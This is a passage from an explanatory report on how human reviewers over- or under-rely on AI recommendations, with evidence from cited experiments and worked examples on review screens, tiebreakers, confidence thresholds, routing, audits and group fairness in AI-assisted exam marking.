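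Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence, but its effect depends on the design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of getting people to check an AI's writing plans and drafts. People were best at judging whether the work contained errors when they saw the plan's assumptions. They did worse with "what if" prompts than with no prompt.

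An easier option is to slow reviewers down before they accept a recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points. An extra click gives the reviewer no new information about whether the recommendation is right, so only teams that accept too many recommendations should use it.

### Making correction as easy as acceptance

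Most review screens make it easier to accept the AI's recommendation than to override it. Accepting takes one click, while overriding requires a new score and perhaps a written reason. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much this difference in effort matters in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 online workers.

The workers looked at tables from company reports and checked statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to imitate errors that language models make. Each person saw ten tables, of which only the last seven counted toward the results. Four of those seven suggestions were wrong. Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things:

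- whether workers who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct value
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10 percent would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95

Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They let more of the AI's errors through but also made fewer needless changes, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent without the requirement. That difference disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made workers less willing to reject suggestions without making them better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

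Whether to remove such a burden therefore depends on whether reviewers rely too much or too little on the AI. If a team lets too many errors through, it can make accepting and overriding a recommendation equally difficult, for example by leaving the score box empty so that the marker types a number either way. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another correct the rejected ones, which adds a handover. If a team overrides too many right recommendations, asking for a reason for overriding may help.

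Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a consistent effect. Beck and colleagues think the workers may already have been doing their best, or may have found the bonus too small or too unlikely. The kinds of errors that workers missed support the first explanation, because a bonus or a better screen won't help workers who don't understand the task. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented values and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for emissions data.

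#### Paying for independent work

A bonus may work better if it rewards effort on the right items. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the observation that accepting a recommendation is free while solving the problem takes effort. A person who wants the best return will accept the AI's answer whenever

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

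If the effort is worth 1 penny, a right answer earns 3 pence, and a wrong answer costs 2 pence, then the last term is 1/5, or 20 percentage points. Someone with a 90 percent chance of being right would then rationally accept a recommendation that has a 70 percent chance of being right.

To offset this, Holstein and colleagues paid extra for correct answers that people worked out themselves. In an image-labeling experiment with 180 participants, one group could earn this bonus on any image and another only on images where the AI had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When the bonus applied to every image, people tried to earn it even where the AI would have done better. Few exam boards will pay markers by the answer, but they could allow more time for answers where the AI has low confidence, which would reduce the same pressure.

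### Choosing reviewers

Workers' attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment, ahead of demographic characteristics. A survey a week earlier had measured the attitudes of 1,230 workers. Workers more skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Hiring skeptics on this basis would be a mistake, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, and such a high error rate favors reviewers who reject more often. Suppose a skeptic accepts 30 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 25 percent of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 45 percent and rejects 15 percent. With four errors in seven, the skeptic is right 72 percent of the time and the enthusiast 68 percent. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the skeptic is right 74.5 percent of the time and the enthusiast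 82 percent.

Expertise is a better guide, but it isn't enough on its own. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced readers. But each experience group contributed only 30 readings per condition, and the larger mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

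Being good at the task may also make people too reluctant to take advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, how well a team answered questions did not predict how well it used AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak ones followed bad advice, and middling teams had the best balance. The study had few teams, but its result is a reason to choose reviewers by measuring how well they tell good advice from bad on the actual task, rather than by seniority or a questionnaire.

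### Letting a second person break ties

If reviewers can't tell good AI advice from bad, an organization can stop giving them advice. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that person's decision is final.

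Berger and colleagues tested this on the ten datasets they had used to measure how people take advice. They combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, then compared the results with those of people who had received advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, all in the hotel-review task, where people were barely better than guessing.

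The second person had to break a tie in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. This extra work is the main drawback, although it is still less work than having two people judge every case.

#### Why the tree does worse when the AI is wrong

When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. The explanation lies in how each procedure settles disagreements:

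| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised person ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker is right | 71% | 47% |

People who get AI advice tend to stick to their first answer, which hurts their accuracy when the AI is right and helps it when the AI is wrong. A tiebreaker has no first answer to stick to. But people often get the same cases wrong as the AI, so the tiebreaker frequently makes the same mistake and outvotes the person who was right. The tree still does better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. If the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong stayed the same, the tree would stop being worthwhile with an AI that was right less than about 53 percent of the time.

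The table also shows that the tree barely improves discrimination. The two success rates add up to 118 percent for tiebreakers, hardly more than the 114 percent for people with advice. Most of the gain comes from siding with the AI more often. On these averages, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would do about as well as asking a tiebreaker. But with the tree, a person has independently reached every final decision, which may matter legally and ethically.

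Shared difficulty also explains why simple calculations overstate the benefit. If all three judgments were independent, with human accuracy *h* and AI accuracy *m*, the tree's accuracy would be

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

With markers who are right 85 percent of the time and an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, this gives 95.2 percent. But if tiebreakers in the 1,000-answer example did only as well as those in the table, they would correctly settle about 85 of the 120 disagreements on which the AI was right and 33 of the 70 on which it was wrong. Adding the 780 answers that the first marker and the AI both got right gives about 898 correct answers, or 89.8 percent. That is higher than the 87.7 percent that people would score if they took advice as badly as the average participant. But reviewer C scores 92 percent, so a team of reviewers like C would lose accuracy by switching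 to the tree.

The tiebreaker's skill also matters. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat individual advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With a low performer, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. An exam board should therefore use its best markers as tiebreakers.

All these results come from recombining old data, and nobody in the studies worked as a tiebreaker. In a live version, tiebreakers would know that every case they received was disputed, which might make them examine cases more closely or second-guess themselves. Mixing in some undisputed cases would prevent this and help detect errors that the first person and the AI share, such as the 30 in the example.

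### How to trial a change

Random assignment can separate the effect of a new procedure from that of an easier exam or an updated AI, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. For training, a team can randomly choose which reviewers go first and train the rest later, so that nobody misses out. For a change to the screen, a small department can randomly assign weeks to the old and new versions and compare each reviewer's performance on the two. Switching back and forth by week doesn't work for training, because reviewers can't unlearn it.

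The trial has to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a new warning lowered reviewer C's over-reliance rate from 40 to 30 percent, C would catch 10 more wrong recommendations per 1,000 answers. But a rise of 1.1 percentage points in C's under-reliance rate would cancel that gain.

That harm is much harder to detect than the benefit. A trial needs about 360 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 40 to 30 percent, if the decisions are independent. It needs about 6,000 right ones to have the same chance of detecting a 1.1-point rise in under-reliance. Finding "no significant increase" in under-reliance in a small trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the team should report the confidence interval for the change in total correct grades.

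Decisions by the same reviewer also tend to resemble each other, which further increases the sample needed. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of test items per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's decisions. With 20 planted errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 360 decisions per group become about 700, which requires 35 reviewers per group. A department with four markers can't run such a trial alone, but several departments could pool their results.

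Finally, the team should test everyone again after the novelty has faded, perhaps one and three months later, with new items of the same difficulty, because early results can be misleading. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items much better while talking to an AI, but their accuracy without it declined over the four-week study. The retests should therefore include some items with the AI's output hidden, and some reviewers should stay on the old procedure until the retests are finished.

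## Changing score thresholds and the routing of cases

Training and better screens change how reviewers handle the items they see. An organization can also change which items reach reviewers, which sometimes removes more errors with less work.

The AI flags an answer as doubtful if its confidence is below one threshold, and its score stands without review if its confidence is above another. Setting the two thresholds separately makes sense because mistakes in setting them cause different problems. If the AI flags too many answers, reviewers waste time and take the next flag less seriously. If too many scores stand unreviewed, students receive wrong grades on answers that nobody read.

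### When to accept the AI's score without review

It is worth reviewing a band of scores only if

(AI error rate − error rate after review) × cost of an error > cost of a review

The error rate after review includes cases where the reviewer changed a correct score to a wrong one. It depends on the reviewers as much as on the AI, so a threshold that works in one department may be wrong in another.

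Suppose the 1,000 answers in the example fall into three bands of AI confidence and reviewer C checks them all. The last column assumes each review costs $1.

| AI confidence | Answers | AI errors | Errors after C's review | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 18 | Never |
| Middle | 300 | 48 | 36 | $25 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 26 | $7.14 |

C makes the grades in the high band less accurate than the AI's own. For instance, C might correct 4 of the 12 errors there but override 10 correct scores. Having C review this band would not help even if the reviews were free.

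The team can then compare ways of routing the answers. In the blind options, people grade the low band without seeing the AI's output and make 20 errors.

| What people do | Answers they handle | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 80 |
| Review the middle and low bands | 400 | 74 |
| Review the middle band, grade the low band blind | 400 | 68 |
| Grade only the low band blind | 100 | 80 |

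Grading 100 answers blind achieves as much here as reviewing all 1,000 with the AI's scores visible. Blind grading usually takes longer per answer. If it cost $2 per answer and assisted review cost $1, switching the low band from assisted review to blind grading would cost an extra $100 and remove six errors, or about $17 per error.

These estimates are uncertain. Suppose C corrected 28 errors in the middle band and introduced 16. The difference of 12 has a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 25, so the team can't be sure that these 300 reviews help. It should pool results from several exams before it moves a threshold. The benefit can also vary within a band. If all the improvement came from the less confident half of the middle band, reviewing the other 150 answers would not reduce the number of errors.

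Some errors also matter more than others. One mark matters much more to a student just below a grade boundary than to one far from it, so a team may want to review scores near a boundary even when the AI is confident. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* proposes using AI scores in Estonia to help assessors concentrate on borderline essays and large disagreements, but it does not test this arrangement. At present, two people grade each upper-secondary essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30 percent, which happened for 8.5 percent of essays in 2024.

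### Assigning cases to the AI, a person or both

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their chest X-ray experiment. They used the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's output. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the AI's output as free. From the radiologists' own treatment recommendations, they estimated that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding.

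For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy left almost every case to the AI if a missed finding cost less than $100. As that cost increased, the share of cases involving a radiologist rose to 51 percent, and in most of those cases the radiologist worked without the AI. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every X-ray.

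The combination of radiologist and AI was seldom the best option at any level of AI confidence. When the AI was uncertain, its help made radiologists less accurate. When it was nearly sure that a finding was absent, the AI alone did better than the combination. Seeing the AI's output didn't make radiologists noticeably faster either.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Training radiologists to do this could therefore change the best routing policy. Agarwal and colleagues also analyzed one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. A grading team copying the method needs three error rates for each band: the AI's, an unaided marker's, and that of a marker who sees the AI's score. The team can measure the unaided marker's error rate by hiding the AI's score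 on a random share of answers.

### Splitting cases by the AI's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simpler split at Google DeepMind. They were studying amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including ones that surpass human experts. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with the most common one. Online raters judged the same sentences by majority vote.

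The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences and the raters' majority on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right on 60.5 percent and the raters on 71.3 percent. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be somewhat smaller. The AI also made about 125 mistakes above the cutoff, more than half its total, which no rater had a chance to correct.

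#### Which kinds of help caused over-reliance

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they compared each group with raters who had no help:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with evidence and reasoning | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict with confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
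| Verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No significant change |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict with evidence and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so average accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing quoted evidence without a verdict worked better. When the AI was right, it raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without help. When a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence decided the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

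An exam system could try the same approach on uncertain answers by highlighting the line of the student's work that bears on a rubric criterion and leaving the score to the marker. The marker would still get some of the benefit of the AI's reading, but would have no number to copy.

In a later round, however, the raters had become better at the task, and showing them evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. Splitting cases by confidence was still useful, because unaided raters improved the combined result.

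#### Why the same split often fails

Low AI confidence is a good reason to involve a person only if the person is likely to do better than the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right on 37.7 percent of the test questions chosen because its confidence was low, while unaided laypeople were right on 28.4 percent. Across all the test questions used for routing, choosing between the AI and people by confidence gave 69.3 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. The study was far too small to detect such a gain reliably. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

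A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was no more successful. The researchers collected judgments on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever the AI or a majority of people had it, would have scored 78.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the AI. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the AI or the people, whichever did better.

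The problem arose partly because confidently wrong answers can escape human review and partly because of the AI's help. On items the AI got wrong, people were 36.7 percent accurate without help and 20.6 percent accurate when they saw three candidate answers from the AI. This comparison was not a randomized experiment, but it fits the other evidence that people who see an AI's answer correct fewer of its mistakes.

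### Routing in exam marking

Exam markers face the same problem, and their AI systems have improved quickly. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) revisits 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich that earlier AI systems had marked. OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra scored each exam and recommended human review of any part with a problem such as illegible writing, conflicting final answers or an unclear rubric.

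Excluding the parts that the model flagged for human review left 62.8 percent of the scoring judgments with the AI. The share ranged from 45.7 percent on an aircraft-engine problem to 71.7 percent on a freeze-drying one. The fit between AI and human totals, measured by R², rose from 0.937 to 0.980, where 1 means all the points lie on a straight line. Some of this rise may be artificial, because the students' subtotals covered different amounts of work, and a student with more remaining parts could earn more points from both graders.

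The study shows that the AI and the human graders tended to disagree on the flagged work. It doesn't show what a complete system would achieve, because nobody regraded the flagged parts. The share of judgments left with the AI doesn't measure time saved either, since the flagged parts may be the slowest to mark. Because the flags are yes-or-no recommendations whose exact criteria are unknown, a team can't make them slightly stricter the way it could with a numerical confidence score.

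Numerical confidence scores can also be unreliable for routing cases. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked models from three companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model gave nearly the same figure every time, averaging about 60 for Claude and 88 for Gemini, and higher confidence never went with smaller errors. A cutoff of 80 could therefore send almost all of Claude's marks to human reviewers and almost none of Gemini's. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that self-reported confidence was the best calibrated of the methods it compared, but the figures clustered near the top of the scale.

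In an earlier ETH study, the system marked each exam ten times and treated the totals that varied least as the most reliable. Kortemeyer points out that this misses repeated mistakes, because if the system misreads a diagram the same way all ten times, the total will look reliable.

Teams also choose the cutoff in different ways, two of which *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes. One uses previously graded answers to set a cutoff that keeps errors in the automatic scores below a limit. The other maximizes Youden's index, which in this setting adds the share of AI errors that people see to the share of correct scores they don't have to check. Limiting errors is easier to explain to students. Youden's index doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does or whether the reviewer would correct it, so a cutoff chosen this way can lead to reviews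 that do no good.

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) adds a filter based on the score itself. AI graders had tended to mark correct work as wrong more often than the reverse, so the system sends every answer with a low AI score to a person and considers only high scores for automatic acceptance. Such caution can leave most of the grading to people. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading open-text legal answers, people had to handle about 70 percent of the items on one calculus exam for the results to match human accuracy.

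### Which way to move the thresholds

If reviewers ignore flags because most of them are false, the AI should flag fewer answers. In the earlier example, it flagged 116 of 1,000 answers, and 18 of those flags were correct. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces this to 45 flags, 16 of them correct. Flag precision rises from 16 to 36 percent, but the AI misses four problems instead of two. If reviewers used to act on half of the correct flags, they caught nine problems. They will catch more under the new threshold only if they act on at least ten of the 16 correct flags, so the team has to measure whether they do.

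Reviewers who over-rely on the AI will accept most of its errors in any extra answers they are sent. It is better to have people grade the uncertain answers blind, if they make fewer errors that way than the AI does. If the blind grade and the AI's score differ, a second person can break the tie.

Reviewers who reject too many correct recommendations do the most damage where the AI is most accurate, as C does in the high band. The team can accept more recommendations in that band without review. It should revisit that decision after training reviewers, because review may become worthwhile once they make fewer needless changes.

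### When the mix of cases changes

A new threshold changes the mix of cases reviewers see, so the error rates that justified it may no longer hold. In the example, 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong when C saw all 1,000. If C sees only the middle and low bands, 88 of 400 are wrong, or 22 percent. C may become more suspicious, which would catch more errors but also cause more needless overrides. C may also tire faster without easy cases in between. Agarwal and colleagues mention a related limit of their analysis, which is that radiologists who know how the system assigns cases may change their expectations about how hard those cases are.

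The AI's error rates can also shift. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, a more lenient prompt brought the scores of all six model setups closer to the human scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error per question fell from 2.48 to 1.88 points, though the study covered only 28 scripts. A team that edits its prompt should therefore measure every band again. If the team wants to apply a threshold to new exams, *SoK* recommends testing it on exam tasks that were not used to set it.

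Cases that an AI scores with high confidence still need checking. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) examined 1,898 question parts from a physics olympiad. The AI scored 1,724 of them with high confidence and raised no flag, but 87 of those scores (5 percent) differed from the official human score by more than one point.

A random audit of automatically accepted answers can detect when this error rate rises. If a team blindly regrades 100 of the 600 high-band answers, it has an 11 percent chance of finding none of the 12 errors. Regrading 300 such answers over a term works better. If the team investigates whenever it finds at least 11 errors, it will have a false alarm in about 4 percent of terms when the true error rate is still 2 percent. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the team will detect the rise almost nine times in ten.

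### When one group's work falls more often in one band

An automated scorer's confidence can differ between groups of students even if nobody intends it to. *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models* (2026) notes that automated systems may struggle with unconventional drawings, which may then need a teacher's review. Students who learned to draw diagrams in another school system might therefore have more of their work in the low-confidence band.

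Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers come from such a group. The AI has high confidence in 60 of them, medium confidence in 90 and low confidence in 50. For the other 800 answers, the counts are 540, 210 and 50. Suppose also that error rates within each band are the same for both groups.

| | This group | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a person handles | 70% | 32.5% |
| Wrong grades with AI alone | 17.8% | 8.1% |
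| Wrong grades if people review the middle and low bands | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Wrong grades if people also grade the low band blind | 11.0% | 5.8% |

Routing narrows the gap, because the group with more uncertain answers gets more human review. But its members still receive twice as many wrong grades, and they may wait longer for results. If the reviewers grade more harshly than the AI, that will also mainly affect this group.

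Mistakes the AI makes with high confidence are harder to find. Suppose six of the 12 errors in the high band fall on this group's 60 answers. The AI is then wrong on 10 percent of those answers and about 1 percent of the other students' high-confidence answers, while the band's overall error rate is still 2 percent. A random audit of 100 answers from the band would include about ten from this group, far too few to reveal the difference. Auditors should therefore sample extra answers from smaller groups and report each group's error rate separately, including whether the errors raised or lowered the grade. The *SoK* review makes a similar point about individual students: a guarantee about agreement with human graders holds on average over many scripts and may not hold for any one candidate.

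Setting a different threshold for each group would route similar answers differently because of who wrote them, and students could reasonably contest that. A rule based on the work itself is easier to defend. For example, if the AI is overconfident about unusual diagrams, the team can send all unusual diagrams to human reviewers, whoever drew them.

Some systems rely on students to decide which cases get a human review. The one in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) emails each student an annotated result and asks for a reply only if an error has lowered the grade. This saves a great deal of work, but students differ in how well they spot mistakes and how willing they are to complain. In Estonia's 2024 upper-secondary essay exam, only 96 of 7,672 students appealed, and 60 percent of the appeals raised the score. Nobody knows how many of the other students would have received a higher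 score if they had appealed.
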